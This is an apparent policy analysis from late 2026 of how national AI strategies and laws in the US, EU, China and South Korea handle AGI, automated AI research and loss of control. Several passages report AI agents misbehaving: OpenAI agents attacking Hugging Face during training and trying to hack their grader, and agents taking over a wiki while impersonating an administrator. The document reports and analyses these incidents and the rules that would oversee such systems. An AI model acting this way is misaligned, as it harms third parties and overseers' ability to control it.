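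Their findings on knowledge help explain why the Commission turned to company heads. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, started with a budget of €46 million, less than half the initial £100 million for Britain's institute. It also has less freedom over hiring and pay, and no mandate for defence or national security, which are the member states' responsibility. France has grouped several existing bodies into an institute called INESIA, which can work on national security but may suffer from rivalry between those bodies. Germany, the EU's largest country, had no such institute. The Commission has since set up a team of 38 people to work on AI risks, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026).

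Europe's influence is also limited. Negele and colleagues estimate that its best models trail the leaders by six to twelve months and that it hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with roughly 75% in the United States. Europe's main source of leverage is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But threatening to withhold these machines from American partners would be risky, because ASML depends on American technology and Europe depends on the United States for security, energy and cloud computing.

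They warned that Europe's access to the best foreign models was not guaranteed. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, American authorities made Anthropic block access to its latest models on national security grounds, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI*. In response, von der Leyen told the company heads and the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, that it was in both sides' interest for European citizens and companies to use the best models safely. Her later claim that Europe can gain most from a technology it does not develop depends on that access.

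The EU's programmes are also scattered and depend heavily on money the EU does not control. It hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, but Negele and colleagues count only about €7 billion of new public money. Five gigafactories would together have about 500,000 advanced chips, while OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025. Several Commission departments and 27 member states share responsibility for the programmes. Member states must agree unanimously on taxes and the EU budget, so one government can delay a response, as Hungary did when it vetoed €18 billion in aid for Ukraine in 2022.

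Negele and colleagues propose an "AGI Preparedness Report", which the Commission's president would order from a politically powerful author and receive within six months. The model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, a mixed precedent because the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations a year later. They raise this objection themselves, but answer that mistakes would be very expensive, because Europe could spend hundreds of billions of euros on data centres and then find that the technology had changed.

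This is a good reason to study data centres before buying them, but much less so for cheap measures. They write that better knowledge of the frontier is mostly a matter of political will, so the Commission could hire more experts for the AI Office without waiting for a report. Their dates also seem late compared with more recent forecasts such as Amodei's, and a plan that took six months to write and years to carry out could easily take effect only after AGI arrives.

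*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) lists loss of control among the threats to Europe and calls for far-reaching action to begin this year. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened the group of outside experts behind it, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center edited the paper, which was written between May and September. It is not an official strategy, because no government or EU institution commissioned it.

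The latest official advice is a blueprint for industry, which Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, presented on 30 November 2026. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reports that it calls for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, and gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up with the two countries. HuffPost Greece reports that it contains ten measures for the period up to 2030 and also proposes changes to taxation and the welfare state. Those changes could matter a great deal if AI replaced many workers, since the 2025 plan offered them mainly training.

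### South Korea's readiness money

South Korea's government proposed 10.1 trillion won for AI in its 2026 budget. About 0.6% of this, 60 billion won, would go to advanced research infrastructure, including "private sector-led Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) readiness projects", according to Asia Business Daily's *Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI, 35.3 Trillion Won for R&D*. The 60 billion won would also fund research centres for AI in particular industries, so the AGI projects would get only part of it. "Readiness" probably means preparing companies to build AGI rather than preparing society for it, because the money is for research infrastructure and the private sector would lead the projects.

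Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister and science minister, has since talked about AGI as something people will achieve. Asia Business Daily's *Construction Begins on National AI Computing Center, Infrastructure Expansion Underway* reports that he did so in May 2026 while urging South Korea to attempt its own frontier models. He argued that the country had built eight noteworthy models with limited resources and could reach the frontier if it invested more aggressively in chips. The government plans to have 260,000 advanced AI chips by 2030, about half as many as the five European gigafactories combined.

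South Korea could meet the main goals of its national AI strategy without AGI. The draft that the National AI Strategy Committee announced in December 2025 aimed for world leadership by 2030 in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Announces AI Action Plan on 100th Day*. DigitalToday's *National AI Strategy Committee releases 8 months of results* reports that the version confirmed in February 2026 has 99 action items and 326 recommendations, and aims to make the country one of the top three AI powers.

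South Korea has an advantage over the EU if it decides to plan for AGI. A government committee coordinates AI policy across all the ministries, and according to DigitalToday it has been a statutory body since January 2026, with ten subcommittees. It could assign AGI preparation to one of them, whereas the EU would first have to settle which powers belong to the EU's institutions and which to its member states.

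### How these documents score

The sources reviewed here do not show whether the current strategies of Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore name AGI, so the table leaves those strategies open. The Athens survey used recent texts for Japan, including a government report from February 2025, but mostly older ones for India and Canada. In November 2025, France, Germany and the Commission announced a "Frontier AI Initiative", which Negele and colleagues describe as an attempt to compete in frontier models, though no details had been published at the time. The Singapore Consensus covers loss of control, but it is a research agenda, not a national strategy.

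| Document | Names AGI | Aims at AGI | Plans for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Yes, twice | Weakly: it would fund computers for models that approach AGI | No |
| South Korea: budget proposal for 2026 | Yes | Probably, through privately led research | Unclear: it depends on what "readiness" means |
| South Korea: AI Action Plan, February 2026 | Not assessed | Not among its headline goals | Not assessed |
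| Canada, India and Japan: texts in the Athens survey, 2000–2025 | No, according to the survey | No | Not assessed |
| Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore: current strategies | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Whether a text names AGI depends partly on what kind of document it is, so these rows do not rank governments. A budget has to describe what the money is for, so it may name AGI where a broader strategy by the same government would not. A law may leave AGI out because its duties apply to any powerful model. The texts also go out of date quickly. Only 17 months after the Commission's plan to compete at the frontier, von der Leyen said Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself.

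## Is it reasonable for a national strategy to leave AGI out?

Governments rarely explain why their AI strategies omit AGI, so most of the reasons come from officials' remarks on other subjects and from researchers who defend the omission. Some of these are good reasons to avoid the word "AGI" and to decline to make AGI a goal. Having no plan for AGI is much harder to defend. Even one of the best-known critics of talk about superintelligence now wants governments to regulate AI that improves itself without human involvement.

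### Doubt that current methods lead to AGI

The simplest reason to leave AGI out is that it may not be coming soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were promising but probably inadequate for AGI.

Some forecasters expect AI systems to improve AI by using a fixed stock of computers more and more efficiently, until ten years of progress take perhaps six months. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives this only a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives it more than 50%.

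Events have weakened this reason. METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI that helps with the research probably accounts for most of the increase. The same month, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued for a year and a half that models lacked basic learning abilities, now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

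None of this proves that AGI is close, since a system can be superb at mathematics and still be unable to run an office. But a government doesn't need to expect AGI to plan for it. States prepare for floods and epidemics that probably won't happen in any given year, because they are possible and would do serious damage. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the odds, but both told Patel that the world needs a plan that makes sense.

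### What a small chance is worth

Suppose a country is writing a five-year AI strategy. All the numbers here are invented:

- **Chance (p).** AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within the five years.
- **Loss (L).** If it arrives and the country is unprepared, the damage comes to £200 billion.
- **Share averted (s).** Preparation would prevent 10% of that damage.
- **Cost (C).** Preparation costs £500 million over the five years.

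The expected saving is the product of the first three numbers:

> p × s × L = 0.05 × 0.10 × £200 billion = £1 billion

This is twice the cost, so preparing is worthwhile even though AGI will probably not arrive. Preparation stops paying when the expected saving falls to the cost:

> break-even chance = C ÷ (s × L) = £0.5 billion ÷ £20 billion = 2.5%

Erdil's lowest figure, 10% within three years, is four times as high. His scenario is more extreme than AGI, so anyone who accepts his figure should give AGI at least the same chance.

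The answer depends just as much on how well preparation works. If it prevented only 2% of the damage, the break-even chance would rise to 12.5%, and the country would lose money at a 5% chance. Such a small benefit is a serious possibility for a medium-sized state, which may have little influence over an AGI that a foreign company builds. "Possible and costly" is therefore slightly too generous as a rule, because without some evidence that the measures would help, a large enough loss could justify spending on almost any remote danger.

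### AI as "normal technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest defence of a strategy without AGI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species that may soon escape human direction.

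Technological change can be divided into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, illustrates these stages with an example from legal practice. Creating a new language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is usually slow because people have to change how they work.

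Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. On this view, governments have many chances to intervene and can worry less about how fast models improve. They accept that AI may eventually outgrow this framework, but think preparing for that now is as futile as trying to predict electricity would have been at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

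This view suits governments that expect larger and surer gains from diffusion, as the American and British governments do in their plans. A hospital that uses AI to save its nurses an hour a day benefits whether or not AGI arrives. *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (Chen, 2026) describes a similar preference in China, where the state favours industrial automation over frontier research and worries about graduates' jobs. The events of 2026 have not weakened this reason much. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Lee Vinsel, 2026) describes people taking up generative AI in such an ordinary way that it is boring to watch.

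However, a government can pursue those gains and prepare for AGI at the same time. Britain funds both new computing and its AI Security Institute, and the institute's work does not hinder schools that use AI to mark homework.

The claim that risks arise only at deployment is weaker. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were slow to buy AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already consulting ChatGPT about clinical decisions. AI companies are bolder still, because they face few rules and can use their newest models immediately. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is even better evidence, because the agents were in a training session, according to Higgins (2026) in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI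 narratives*, and the harm came before any customer had the product. If an agent that can reach the internet counts as "deployed", a government that wants to act at deployment has to look inside the laboratories.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also reject the expected-cost calculation. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because forecasters lack both the record of similar events that car insurers have and the exact model that poker players have. The AI Futures Project replies that the same is true of nuclear war. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war, and states plan for one anyway. The calculation also doesn't require an exact probability, since a minister only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2.5%. But the other three numbers are guesses as well, so the result can guide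 a decision only when it is not close.

The group also compares AI with COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people dismissed the prospect of a pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. The comparison is a fair warning against waiting for certainty, but it is less useful for estimating the danger because, unlike pandemics, AGI has no precedent.

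### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal, and concluded that its unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan responded to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

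They consider such measures expensive and brittle. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and rivals can match the best models within months. They would rather spend the money on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, for example by testing the security of hospitals and power grids and checking orders of synthetic DNA.

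This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but it doesn't justify government inaction. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where they agree with people who fear superintelligence. The companies' promise in September to hire auditors is a start, but it is voluntary.

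Narayanan's emphasis has changed when he discusses AI that improves itself. In September 2025, he and Kapoor wrote that their framework would hold even if AI systems began to improve their own abilities. By July 2026, he was telling a machine-learning conference that it holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, giving recursive self-improvement as an example (Narayanan 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*).

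In a post that September, Narayanan discussed a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its work AI systems do. He denied that it meant superintelligence was close. He noted that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. He expected the same in research, because people would still do the parts that are hard to specify as tasks. In his own tests of AI agents, he had found weaknesses in creativity and judgment, though he thought developers might soon overcome them.

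But he sees those remaining human tasks as a safeguard as well as a bottleneck. If companies removed people from the loop entirely, they could lose control of the process. He called this kind of loop a "much more important and tractable target for regulation" than superintelligence or computing power thresholds. He still expects limits outside the laboratory to prevent a sudden leap to superintelligence. A government that adopted his whole view could therefore leave AGI out of its strategy, but it would need rules for fully automated AI research.

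### No agreed definition

Officials may also avoid AGI because it has no agreed definition. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that intelligence is not well defined and does not fit on a single scale, and that governments should care about the power AI gives people. Trivium China suggests that the Chinese government may not want to base national strategy on a contested concept. The lack of an agreed definition is a good reason to keep "AGI" out of a law, because companies could dispute whether the law applied to them.

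The AI Futures Project jokingly compares intelligence to size. It is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. Similarly, a system far better than people at everything would be superintelligent by any definition. The comparison works for extreme cases but does not help a regulator with a borderline one.

A better reply is that a plan can use an observable trigger, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. Narayanan's closed loop would be one, because an inspector can check whether people still choose the experiments and review the results. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, tries to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and to identify which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Although the meaning of AGI remains unsettled, recent progress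 has given governments something more measurable to plan around, since METR can now estimate, though only roughly, how much AI speeds up research.

### Feeding a race or alarming the public

A strategy that mentions AGI could make rivals hurry. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a global treaty on superintelligence. Announcing a project could also invite an attack. Under a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage any attempt to gain dominance through superintelligence, to deter each other from trying. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz finds the idea interesting if its assumptions hold, but notes that it relies on several.

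The invented country shows how much this matters. Suppose its preparations cause other states to speed up, and so raise the chance of AGI within five years:

| Case | Chance of AGI | Expected damage plus cost |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 5% | £10 billion |
| Preparation, no effect on the race | 5% | £9.5 billion |
| Preparation, slight acceleration | 5.28% | £10 billion |
| Preparation, more acceleration | 6% | £11.3 billion |

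Raising the chance by less than a third of a percentage point cancels the whole benefit of preparing. The margin is this small because preparation prevents only a tenth of the damage. If it prevented half, the chance could rise to 9.5% before preparing became worse than doing nothing. The example also ignores AGI's benefits, which a faster race would bring sooner, along with the damage.

The fear of a race is therefore a strong argument against a national project to build AGI, such as the one the US-China commission recommended, but a weak one against an emergency team or checks on DNA orders, which give a foreign laboratory no reason to work faster. The fear is no less reasonable now, since Trump still judges safeguards by their effect on the contest with China. But company heads and governments have been calling for a slower pace since September, which makes it easier to publish a plan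 without seeming to join the race.

Fear of alarming the public is harder to document, because a government with this motive would be unlikely to announce it. Outside government, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) argued that AI's risks and their remedies are often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Higgins complains that journalists panicked over the Hugging Face attack and repeated the industry's story of powerful agents, when later reporting found that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly. Higgins is right that this failure makes the agents less mysterious, but it also strengthens the case for a plan, because inspectors can check whether a company has restricted its agents.

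Leaving AGI out of a strategy is no longer an effective way to keep people calm. Andy Burnham has read a warning about self-improving AI aloud to MPs, and Ursula von der Leyen raised the same danger in her State of the Union speech. People who have heard their leaders describe the problem may worry more if no plan follows.

### Leaving it to companies or to secret work

Trump praised the AI companies' "self-policing" when they signed the White House Accord. Relying on companies makes some sense, because their staff see new models first and understand them best. But the events of 2026 have weakened this reason for leaving AGI out of a national strategy more than any other.

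After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published an account of it and gave outside researchers access to information about it. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, notes that no American rule required this much disclosure. OpenAI was less open about another case, in which its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. One account imitated an administrator's username by swapping in a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before it became public.

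Even a company that invites scrutiny may withhold the most important evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's November study and then, shortly before selling shares to the public, redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic said the details might help other companies develop similar techniques. That is a reasonable concern, but a government relying on the published version would have to set policy without that evidence.

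A government that leaves AGI out of its strategy may be preparing for it in secret. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a test of hacking ability would help developers train their models to pass it. But a hospital or an electricity company cannot rehearse its part in a plan it has never seen, and Parliament or Congress cannot tell whether the plan exists. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reported in August 2026 that both sides of the debate over AI regulation opposed a White House framework. A government could keep its tests classified and still publish who would take charge in an emergency.

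## Which risks from AGI do existing rules cover, and which are left out?

Existing AI rules mainly cover the worst harms a powerful model could cause, such as a deadly cyberattack, and much less the research that might lead to AGI. If a company found that its models had doubled the pace of its own AI research, the main AI rules in the United States, the EU and China would not require it to report this as an incident. In 2026, Anthropic was close to that point or had already reached it, so its case is a good test of the rules.

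### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

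The estimate is less certain than that interval suggests. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely it tracks wider abilities.

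METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

A twofold gain in results implies a much larger change in how the researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computing power still supplies one, better methods must supply three. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra says that methods must improve two to three times as fast.

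Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra's best guess for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The squaring depends on a very simple model, so ten is a rough figure, but an official who read of a "twofold" speed-up could easily underestimate how much of the research AI already does.

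Outsiders cannot check the central finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR disclosed that they did. According to Bot Mutiny, this material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

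### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's safety policy. The first is for a model to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to this. The second is for the pace of progress to double, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to produce even more acceleration.

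The company changed its account in the papers it filed to sell shares. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models.

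The policy allows this because Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectations is sensible because test scores improve only after the underlying research is finished. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

An exact threshold also invites arguments about small differences. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from the private version, so the public statement was true but did not show how close the figure was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. According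 to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. Cotra, who had seen only the public evidence, concluded in November that the company had crossed the threshold.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, it plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment systematically. It lists stricter measures only as industry-wide recommendations, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic has no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models without substantial human oversight, and is considering policy changes to keep people in control. Keeping that oversight would be a real limit, but the company could change its mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in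 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

### Who must be told in the United States

Anthropic was about to sell shares, and American law requires companies to warn investors about important risks, which is how the public learned that the company had met its threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A company that was not raising money from the public could have reached the same conclusion without telling anyone.

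California's SB 53 was the only one of the three main state laws in force at the time. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
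- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If death or serious injury is imminent, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Faster research is not on the list of reportable incidents. Nor is it a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

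The state could still learn of the acceleration, though more slowly. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If Anthropic's staff concluded that automated research made a model more likely to evade control, the company should report this in its next summary. However, if research were moving twice as fast, a company could make as much progress between summaries as it used to make in six months.

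The summary is also only as reliable as the company's own assessment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

California also requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic put its research threshold in that framework and then ignored it, the attorney general could sue, but the law gives no official the power to stop the research. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger.

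The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers the same four kinds of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report one after they have good reason to believe it has occurred. Reports and quarterly summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass both to other agencies. California's law expressly allows incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to be passed to other agencies but does not mention passing on the quarterly summaries.

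Large developers must also have a current disclosure statement on file before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, and the office does not decide whether a model is safe. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would not have covered a model that a company used only for its own research.

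Pozza, Scott and White point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the new office can make rules. For example, it can require follow-up reports after an incident, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary. Making faster research itself a reportable incident would probably take a new law.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of risks from internal use, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. These could reveal that a company had played down its own acceleration, but they start only on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts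 Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cotra's simplest extrapolation, which she calls naive, puts superintelligence before that date.

At the federal level, the June order and the White House Accord rely on companies' consent, so neither gives an official the power to stop the work.

### What Brussels could do

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

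The code is the only one of these texts that deals directly with automated AI research. Signatories must consider a model's ability to automate such research when they look for systemic risks, and they must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. They send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, so the office should learn about an acceleration like Anthropic's if the company considers it relevant to a model it sells in Europe.

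The acceleration would still not be an incident. The code sets these deadlines for a first report:

- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere.
- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

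The Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. Since August 2026 it has been able to make a company restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market, and to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The most important research may involve models that are not on the market, and the EU AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on sale. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. Anthropic could argue that a research model fits this description. The Commission could answer that a model which builds Claude's successors is essential to Claude. Even if the Commission won, it could keep a model out of Europe but could not make a laboratory in San Francisco stop using it.

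### What China's framework and emergency plan add

China's rules for generative AI services apply to models that companies offer to the public, so they also leave out internal research. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which bodies under the internet regulator published in September 2025, is broader. It warns that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, and it recommends emergency controls for extreme cases. But it is guidance, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. It also sets no deadline for reporting an acceleration in research.

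The national emergency plan of February 2025 has more authority because the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it together. It lists AI safety among the dangers officials should prepare for and sets out a chain of command from local governments to the central leadership. This would help once an AI system had caused an emergency. A doubling in the speed of research causes no visible damage, so it would give officials no obvious reason to use the plan.

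China's shortest reporting deadlines are in its cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. DeepSeek would have to report quickly if a model disabled its network, but not if the model doubled the pace of the company's research. Chinese officials could probably still stop the work if they heard about it, since the state has many ways to put pressure on a company. But they would be using general political power, and no published rule specifies when they should intervene.

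### Loss of control

In February, Bengio and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes the tests less reliable. Experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

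The incidents since then, including the Hugging Face attack, make the report look slightly dated because they show that some of the behaviour it describes now occurs outside tests designed to provoke it. People regained control each time, so the incidents do not contradict the report's main conclusion.

The Hugging Face attack also shows a weakness in the state laws. The known damage was small and included no deaths or injuries. OpenAI would have had to report the attack to California only if the agents' attempt to hack the program that graded their work counted as deceiving their developer and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have made that judgment first. Most cases of "deviation" on the Apollo scale would go unreported, although these are the cases that could give officials early warning.

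Europe covers loss of control better because its code requires companies to assess the risk before anyone is hurt. But every rule described so far relies on regulating the developer, and fining the developer would not shut down a model running on hijacked computers in a dozen countries. China's emergency plan at least specifies who would direct a domestic response, while the state laws and the AI Act do not create a body to do so.

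### A rival state's sudden lead

If a Chinese laboratory, rather than Anthropic, had doubled the speed of its research, no American state would receive a report unless the laboratory did business there, and the EU would have little claim to one unless the laboratory sold models in Europe. Reporting laws also work poorly against a rival government, which could order its companies not to report. The AI Act excludes military and national security uses.

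Governments have to rely on spies, export controls and the published results of foreign models to deal with AGI projects abroad. America's AI Action Plan calls for its intelligence agencies to watch foreign projects, and the Pentagon's steering committee must study adversaries' pursuit of AGI. This work could provide a warning, but neither the plan nor the committee's mandate sets out how the United States would respond.

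A rival could also take the lead by stealing a model. In California and New York, developers do not have to report stolen weights unless the theft leads to death, injury or some other catastrophe. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a company's best model without triggering California's 15-day reporting deadline or New York's 72-hour one. Californian employees who spoke up would have more protection, because SB 53's whistleblower provisions also cover thefts that cause property damage. Under the EU code, a signatory would have to report a theft of weights within five days.

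### Rapid loss of jobs

The AI laws barely address unemployment. The state laws define catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage, so a million job losses caused by a model would not count. China's safety framework mentions AI's effect on employment but requires nothing of employers.

Ordinary labour law does more to address job losses. American employers with at least 100 workers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York asks on its notice form whether automation was a cause. EU employers must consult workers' representatives about collective redundancies and notify the authorities, and the redundancies normally cannot take effect until 30 days after that notification. Chinese employers must explain large layoffs to their staff or union 30 days ahead and report them to the labour authorities. All three systems also have unemployment benefits.

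These rules would work tolerably well if AI replaced workers one company at a time, but much less well if demand for labour fell suddenly. Most American states pay unemployment benefits for no more than 26 weeks, on the assumption that people can find other jobs. Companies also don't have to file layoff notices when they stop hiring, so a great many openings for young people could disappear without any being filed.

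### How far the rules reach

In this table, a risk is covered if somebody must tell an official about it and the official has the legal power to respond. It is partly covered if only one of these is true, or both are true only in some cases.

| Risk | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up twofold | Partly: a summary to state officials if the company sees a catastrophic risk | Partly: companies must consider it for models they sell | Not covered by a specific rule |
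| Loss of control | Partly: mainly after death or injury | Covered for models on the market; doubtful for internal ones | Partly: guidance and a general emergency plan |
| A rival state's sudden lead | Not covered | Not covered, though signatories must report stolen weights | Not covered |
| Rapid loss of jobs | Partly: layoff notices and temporary benefits | Partly: consultation, notices and benefits | Partly: layoff reports and benefits |

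### Do laws and safety institutes make up for silent strategies?

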